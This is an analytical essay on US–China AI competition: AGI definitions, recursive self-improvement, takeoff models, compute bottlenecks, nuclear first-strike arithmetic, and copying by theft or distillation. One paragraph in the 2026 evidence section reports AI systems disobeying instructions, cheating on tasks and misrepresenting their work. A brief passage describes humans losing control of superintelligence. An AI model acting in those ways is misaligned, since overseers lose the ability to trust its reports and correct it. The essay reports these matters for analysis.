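# How beliefs about AGI and decisive advantage determine which US–China AI gap matters

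## The question and the terms it depends on

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and executives say the two countries are in a race. They agree much less about what winning would mean. Some strategists want above all to keep the most capable models in American hands, because they expect advanced AI to improve itself quickly and give its first owner lasting power. Others expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they care more about who uses it, who manufactures with it and whose products the rest of the world buys.

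Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds frame the dispute as a single question in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note on US technology controls published on 2 December 2026. If AI models become able to build their own successors without human help, does the frontrunner then have a decisive lead, or do the effects play out gradually? They place Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on one side with many "tech hawks", who think the US has a limited window in which to use its advantage in computing power. The hawks want tighter controls on China's access to chips. They also want these controls because, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American companies ought to slow down, those companies can reasonably do so only if China slows down too.

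Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until its board asked him to resign in late 2026, and other industry figures take the other side, regarding self-improvement as one more step in normal AI development. They think tighter controls would only speed up China's effort to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A firm could give such a system its bookkeeping, programming and contract law without losing quality. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, adopts a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter ("most economically valuable work" at or above human level) and lists seven others. Some set the bar at a typical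 worker, others at the best professional in virtually every field. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap between them comes from the wording of the question rather than disagreement about the technology.

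Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a more demanding definition in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, where he describes AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power. Anyone who adopts this definition assumes part of what the two camps dispute, because self-improvement is the hawks' reason for expecting a decisive lead.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to build more capable AI, and it comes in degrees. At the low end, engineers at the leading laboratories have for years used AI to write code and optimise how chips run. At the high end, models would build their successors with no human intervention, which Goujon and Reynolds call "full RSI". They judge that this is not yet possible but may be near.

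Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, often called superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways to measure its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used elapsed time, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic output, calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The two measures can give different results. If a laboratory went from AGI to superintelligence in six months and kept the result in-house, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's measure but would not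 show up in output statistics. In the American debate, a "short" takeoff usually means one lasting months or a few years.

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state would have one if, for example, it could disable every rival's nuclear forces while suffering little harm itself. Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US was by every measure more powerful but still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are good evidence that greater power does not reliably give a state control over others. They are weaker evidence against decisive advantage as Bostrom defined it, because a state could dominate the world and still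 fail Mateusz's stricter test, which requires the winner to impose its values on other countries without doing unacceptable moral harm.

The rival picture borrows its vocabulary from economic history. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, finds uses in most sectors and pays off fully only after complementary changes in the organisations that use it. Electricity is the standard example. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, public bodies and countries, and it has a shallow and a deep form. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, which is very fast diffusion if one counts users. A hospital that has redesigned its admissions, staffing and record-keeping around AI has gone through the slower kind, and economists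 who expect AI to resemble electricity look mostly at that. (The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025, concerned the licensing of chip exports and is a different thing.)

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Training takes a great deal of it. Huang wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained its new model, Astra, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reported that he had first posted a figure of 300,000 and then deleted it. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Selling Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese customer, for example, currently requires a licence from the US Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

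US government documents have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" since the executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). However, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, and some agencies still use both terms, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

### The gaps a strategist could track

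Froman asks what would follow if the US and China both reached AGI, perhaps six months apart. What could happen in those six months to put the first country in a categorically different position? If the answer is "nothing much", he suggests, the US may be racing toward the wrong finish line. There are at least five distances between the two countries that someone could reasonably call the AI gap:

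- frontier models, meaning the time or capability by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's;
- compute, meaning the computing power that each country's developers can actually use, whether they own it or rent it abroad;
- adoption at home, in firms, public services and the armed forces;
- manufacturing and robotics, meaning the capacity to build AI into physical production;
- share of foreign markets, meaning whose chips, cloud services and models other countries run on.

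A country can be ahead on some of these and behind on others. Froman thinks American firms have concentrated on large models and the infrastructure behind them, while China has put more of its effort into "wiring intelligence into the physical economy". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory differently, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the remark as typical of officials who do not expect AGI soon.

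The gaps also interact, and two of them conflict directly. When Nvidia sells an advanced chip to a Chinese company, the American share of a foreign market rises and the American lead in compute shrinks. No chip policy can maximise both, so an official needs a view, even an unspoken one, about which is worth more.

### Four beliefs that often travel together

That view usually rests on several expectations about AI. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular together in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT: "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". The article describes a fast takeoff as AGI arriving suddenly, a common description that combines the arrival of AGI with the speed of what follows. It also uses decisive advantage to mean both gaining dominance and keeping it permanently. Separating these ideas gives four beliefs: that AGI will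 come soon, that takeoff will be short, that a lead in AI will turn into power over rivals, and that this power will last.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, show how people join the four beliefs into one argument, which they call the dominance doctrine. In this argument, AI systems take over AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of those systems, so even a small early lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, becomes able to neutralise its opponents easily, and shuts down every other AI programme. After that, no challenger can arise. Each step depends on the one before it, so doubts add up quickly. A strategist who gave each of the four beliefs a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 24 percent. That could still justify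 a costly policy, given the stakes, but it is far less confidence than talk of a race tends to convey.

We can't infer much about the speed of takeoff from the date of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly once AGI exists, giving states and societies time to adapt. Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who think a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligent AI, because hardware, data or diminishing returns would slow progress. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues for a faster takeoff. He says AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level within a few years in many domains, and that going from expert level to beyond the top geniuses ought to take less time because the distance is smaller. In chess and Go, too, only a few years separated AI's first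 wins over professionals from its wins over everybody. But those games have clear rules and immediate results, and it is uncertain how far the pattern applies to research, where an experiment may need scarce chips and take weeks.

Alexander also expects superhuman AI to exist before human-level AI has finished diffusing. A person can therefore believe in both a short takeoff and slow diffusion, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat the two speeds as separate points of disagreement. AI could progress very rapidly inside a few laboratories while offices and factories changed slowly, and an observer who watched only the economy would miss that progress.

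Whether a lead in AI gives a country power over its rivals depends partly on military factors. A rival with nuclear weapons can still threaten retaliation against a country with much better software, so AI would have to produce something that defeats deterrence for the lead to bring dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a large enough lead is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, in part because a state that feared being left behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Doubting that AI will bring dominance is no reason to worry less about AI in general because, as Mateusz observes, a system might be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably shifting the balance of power toward one country.

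To keep its power, the winner must also prevent new challengers from emerging, stay united at home, and remain in control of the AI. Amadori and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the winner would stay united. The writers they group under an "extinction doctrine" accept much of the dominance argument about the pace of progress, but expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, in which case the first country to build it would not hold the power.

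Huang accepts the earliest belief in the chain but not the later ones. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI "has already been achieved", which conflicts with recent research papers, as Kahn noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). He said it again in September about Astra. In December 2025 he had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the global AI race would not end in one decisive moment, as Dixit reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI progress will come in waves* (2025), and a year later Goujon and Reynolds still counted him among those who play down self-improvement. These positions are consistent, because AGI can already exist and be followed by years of ordinary competition. They were also good for Nvidia. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and the same could be asked of his view that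 selling chips to China does little harm.

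## How a short takeoff would widen a small lead

The dominance argument depends on a head start of a few months growing into a much larger lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thought it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress fit into months or less. It would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research.

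Engineers have long relied on a similar loop, using better chips to run better chip-design software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI could take over more of the work than earlier tools did. They estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI has the computing power to generate (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) by the 500,000 or so that models used on tasks of up to eight hours in one benchmark of AI research. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

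Most writers concentrate on software, because a company can deploy an improved model almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of hardware stayed the same. Software here covers training methods, model architectures, data and the tools around a model. Past gains have been large. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

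### A simple growth model

A short equation shows what the loop would do to a lead. Let A be the quality of a developer's AI software, for example how much research it can do on a given set of chips, and suppose that

dA/dt = gA^(1+β)

where g sets the pace and β is the strength of the feedback that remains after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. If β is zero, A grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If β is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date, t*.

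Now add a follower that goes through exactly the same stages τ months later. With β at zero, the leader's software is always e^(gτ) times as good as the follower's. With β above zero, the equation has the solution A = (βg(t* − t))^(−1/β), so the ratio between leader and follower is

((t* − t + τ)/(t* − t))^(1/β)

which grows without limit as t approaches t*. The table shows the ratio for a follower six months behind. In each row the leader's software starts out improving by about 8 percent a month, which puts t* at month 24 when β is 0.5.

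| Feedback | Start | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| β = 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 9 | 49 |

The follower always reaches each level of software six months after the leader. But with β at 0.5, the leader's software is 576 times as good by month 23 as it was at the start, while the follower's is only about 12 times as good as that starting level, because software by then improves much more in six months. An analyst who reported only the six-month lag would be correct every month but would miss the widening gap in software quality.

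These ratios measure efficiency, and a 49-fold gain in efficiency does not make a model 49 times as intelligent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relates training compute to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On its figures, a 49-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 25 points, and the initial 1.6-fold lead to about 3. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from the much later Claude Opus 4.8.

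A lead can also become more valuable without a near-instant jump in capabilities. If both developers sped up to ten times today's pace and stayed there, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate.

The growth would stop before t*, because hardware can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Ord argues that the curve can become vertical only if generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. A three-month training run in every round would prevent that, however much each round achieved. A developer six months ahead would then be two rounds ahead, and the gap would still widen if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the one before.

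A ceiling on capability would matter more, because it would let the follower catch up. If the leader hit its hardware's limit in month 23, the follower would reach the same level in month 29, and the ratio would return to one. The lead's value would then depend on what the leader could do with it in those six months. The equation also assumes that both developers follow the same path. A rival that copied the leader's work would catch up sooner, and one with far fewer chips would fall further behind in time as well as in capability.

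### Estimates of the feedback

Nobody can observe β directly, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI. Economists estimate it from past data by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They call the ratio of these two rates r, the returns to research effort. An r above 1 means that doubling the effort has more than doubled the quality of the software. In that case β is above zero, and progress should speed up once AI does all the research itself.

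Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI made such estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain. The 90 percent intervals together span 0.38 to 3.21, and only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

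Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a β of 0.39. They take 4.5 months as the first doubling time, based on recent estimates of software progress. Each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months AI progress is ten times as fast as today. With these figures, the formula above puts t* about 19 months after AI takes over the research. A developer six months ahead would have software twice as good as its rival's at the start, five times as good after a year, and about 35 times as good in month 17.

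A count of papers is weak evidence for that conclusion, and one part of the average looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6. The standard model, as Ord describes it, allows a factor of two at most, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If we cap the factor at two and keep the same r, β falls to about 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years.

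Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. This gives an r just under 1, so on this measure progress would slowly fade rather than accelerate. They then consider a case where the number of automated researchers grows but the computing power for experiments does not. Because they attribute about two-thirds of research output to compute, every estimate of r shrinks to about a third of its size, which puts all of them below 1.

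These estimates could be too high or too low. The data come from years when compute grew very quickly, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also count researchers without accounting for ability, although a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

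### Compute, experiments and human judgement

Whether a shortage of compute slows the loop depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments. A good researcher wastes fewer runs and can often learn from a small model what will work in a large one. But some ideas fail only at full scale, so testing them requires a large run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies appear to have shifted strongly towards it, as expected if compute and researchers' work can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 leaves an intelligence explosion possible. When they allowed for the possibility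 that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The sample of 27 observations is too small to settle the matter, and a main input is doubtful. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies use a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent.

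Compute could be a partial bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which compute and researchers can partly replace each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that pace, a six-month lead would still contain about 15 years of progress at today's rate. The bottleneck would slow the leader, but a rival with fewer chips could not make up the difference by running more automated researchers.

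Human judgement could hold the loop back in a similar way. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, the whole process could go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. AI has so far done best where results are easy to check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of chip code for the protein-folding program AlphaFold over 15 percent better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. By contrast, Muon, a training method that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 percent, came from original human research. If AI speeds up only the kind of work it did on the chip code, Cunningham and colleagues expect a spurt of growth that stalls once the easy improvements run out.

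Training time and data could also limit a takeoff. Large training runs can last three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main run. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the results, while biology often needs slow and costly experiments. A takeoff could therefore be narrow, with one country's lead growing greatly in software and mathematics but barely changing in drug development or manufacturing.

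### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have automated much of their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI can also complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this estimate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026.

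But more automation may not mean faster progress. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. People then have to step in. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model can also do well on a benchmark without speeding up real work.

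Tests of research skill beyond coding have given mixed results. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 Claude models. Another AI system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

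Kirgis and colleagues set a more open-ended task in July 2026. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and a budget of thousands of dollars, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, though two papers are a very small sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the usual benchmarks make agents look more capable because they consist of narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify.

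Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9 percent a point when spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

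The threshold assumes that r is exactly 1. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent. So even if the engineers' answers are accurate, the available data can't show whether the industry is above or below it.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) 8 percent, that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. These forecasts of acceleration predate most of the evidence above. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was predicting automation, which would not necessarily lead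 to acceleration.

According to its model card, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates about a 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If the faster pace continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a human expert several months. At the older pace, it could complete only about a month's work by then.

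Both paces come from years when developers could keep adding computing power, and politics may make that harder. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that, if progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth, and therefore growth in the computing power that revenue pays for.

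## Whether an AI lead can become decisive power

A country with far better AI software than its rival still has to turn that software into power over the rival. According to the dominance argument, a large lead gives the leading country new military, cyber or economic capabilities. It uses them before its rival can respond, then stops the rival from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

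Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in detail that an AI lead can become decisive military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more cautious version. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent. Such a model might yield a "wonder weapon", for example a hacking capability that left an enemy unable to retaliate. Mitre drew his testimony from a RAND paper with Joel Predd, which also lists a broader shift in the balance of power as a separate problem, so an AI lead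 could matter a great deal without suddenly producing a weapon.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could win conflicts that stayed below the nuclear threshold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be the only one with superintelligence and could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Only the monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's standard, because a country could win a regional war with its AI and still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

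### From designs to weapons in the field

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in military technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, his main example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

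To fit 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress into one to three years, technology would have to advance 7 to 30 times as fast as usual. With a lead of only six months, the figure rises to 40 to 60 times. The coalition fought with weapons already in service, so the faster pace would have to apply to production and training as well as design.

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that an AI lead would become decisive power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines an AI producing a brilliant idea for controlling drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small production questions, and get a military to change how it operates. The people in those organisations have conflicting interests and know things they do not share, problems that more intelligence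 cannot simply remove.

Armed forces can be slow to adopt even finished software. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique for the Asia Society, that American approval of a model for classified work can take over 12 months. He cites reports that the US planned its recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old. A year's delay would more than use up a six-month lead. But a government could waive the rules that cause this delay if it thought the stakes were high enough, while a missile factory would still take time to build.

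The usual reply is that AI would run industry too. Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate physical work, robot factories to multiply, and growth to reach tens of percent a year. The leader could then produce billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. If two economies started at the same size, and the leader's grew by 30 percent a year while its rival's grew by 5 percent, the leader's would be only 24 percent larger after one year but about eight times as large after ten. This route to dominance therefore needs a lead that lasts for years, and a strategist who expects the decisive period to be a few months can't rely on it.

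Whether an AI lead becomes decisive also depends on industrial capacity, where China is strong. Aschenbrenner himself expects electricity and construction to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips do, and notes that China added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the US has in total. If factories and power stations decide the contest, the country with the better models may not gain the most from them. *Against racing to AGI* cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which would be hard to build quickly if robotics progresses slowly.

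Cyber weapons avoid most of these delays because a country can use them without building anything new. Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of only months therefore relies on hacking that could shut down an opponent's armed forces. Fearon accepts that such hacking could greatly help conventional operations in the short run, though he does not know whether it is realistic. He expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force before the victim repaired its systems.

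The advantage may be brief. When Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its hacking skill in 2026, Graylin pointed to benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already publicly available, performed equally well. He concludes that software advantages could disappear within weeks or months unless the leader used them immediately, untested, in an all-out strike. This is a serious objection to planning a lasting world order around a hacking tool, though less of one for a government willing to strike.

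### Nuclear forces

China has nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1991, and this limits what even a very large technological lead could achieve. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not stopped it from developing more. A crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

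To escape this, a country would need to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or block nearly all of the ones the rival launches. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

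A first strike would have to be almost perfectly reliable to disarm a nuclear rival. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, and on average two survive. For a 95 percent chance that none survives, the attacker would need a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each warhead. If missile defence stops nine in ten of the warheads that survive the 99 percent strike, the chance that none gets through rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves the attacker with a nearly one-in-five risk of losing at least one city.

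The calculation treats each warhead separately, so it may be wrong in either direction. An error in the attacker's sensors could spare dozens of weapons at once, while a successful attack on the rival's command system could prevent it from launching any of them, at least for a time.

No government could test these figures before it acted. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also make each step harder by adding decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, choosing launch plans at random, or keeping missile submarines in an inland lake such as Lake Baikal. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear device that agents had already smuggled into a port. Fearon suggests that if drug smugglers can get large cargoes past border guards, a state could do the same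 with a few small bombs.

One reply is that the country ahead in AI may not need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical, and counts the strike as a success if the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage" from retaliation. Political leaders disagree about how much damage is acceptable, and one who expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence might accept a great deal.

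Another reply is that people are poor judges of what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and others, compares such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and argues that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such a system.

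Both replies show that Fearon's argument depends partly on time, though neither gives a leader grounds for confidence in an attack. A country can put more bombers in the air within hours, but building new submarines takes years, and a country that doesn't know hackers have entered its command system has no reason to change it. His argument is strongest if the leader's advantage builds visibly over several years, and weaker if the takeoff is short and a company keeps it secret.

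### Copying the leader

A rival does not have to match the leader's research if it can copy the results. It could steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A rival could also learn from published papers and openly released models, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions.

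Advocates and critics of racing agree that theft is a serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* describes a security scale from one to five, where five means that a developer can defend itself against a well-resourced state's top-priority operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about two or three, and think that reaching four or five would take far more than a few months. Aschenbrenner called it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories, given their security in 2024. He warned that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

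Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories to guard their secrets closely, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a huge lead may be impossible to keep. AI may help to settle this, since it can find security holes for attackers or fix them for defenders, and nobody yet knows which side gains more. A thief also gets only the model that existed on the day of the theft. In a fast takeoff the leader would soon have a better one, so a rival would have to keep stealing to stay close. A rival with fewer chips could also run fewer copies of what it had stolen.

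Open publication spreads methods more slowly and in both directions. According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with each major model, and the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A country that expected a decisive advantage would have good reason to stop publishing its best methods, but it would lose some of the criticism and outside ideas that openness brings.

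Distillation is at the centre of the current dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

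All of these sources may have an interest in the answer they give. Washington wants support for restrictions, and Chinese developers want credit for their work. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, since China publishes more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and educates about half of the world's AI researchers. But a country can have excellent researchers who also distil foreign models. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training comparable models with and without the American outputs, and neither side has offered such a comparison.

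The leader can cut off distillation, which requires access to the stronger model. If companies used their best models only for their own research, outsiders could copy only what they managed to steal. The gap could then widen quickly if distillation explains most of China's catching up, but secrecy would help much less if Chinese researchers did most of it themselves.

Critics of racing often point to how fast past leads disappeared. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence about competition between released products in 2024 and early 2025, but little evidence about a period in which the leader doesn't release its strongest models and those models do most of the research.

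### The American nuclear monopoly

Graylin reminds advocates of decisive advantage that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, makes a similar comparison in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang says Chinese laboratories are not years behind, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the US may be unable to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it was unable to keep one on the bomb.

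The US nuclear monopoly shows that a determined rival can catch up even when the technology is secret and very hard to build. The US tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. The monopoly also did not automatically bring obedience. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the US was still the only nuclear power. However, the US had few bombs for much of this period, with only about a dozen in 1947.

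But the US never tried to use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union by force. Its restraint is better evidence about American politics after a long war than about what a more ruthless government could have achieved. The bomb also couldn't help scientists design better bombs, so the lead did not reinforce itself. If AI sped up military research tenfold, the four years the monopoly lasted would be enough for 40 years of progress. Using the precedent to dismiss a short takeoff assumes that progress will continue at roughly its 1940s speed.

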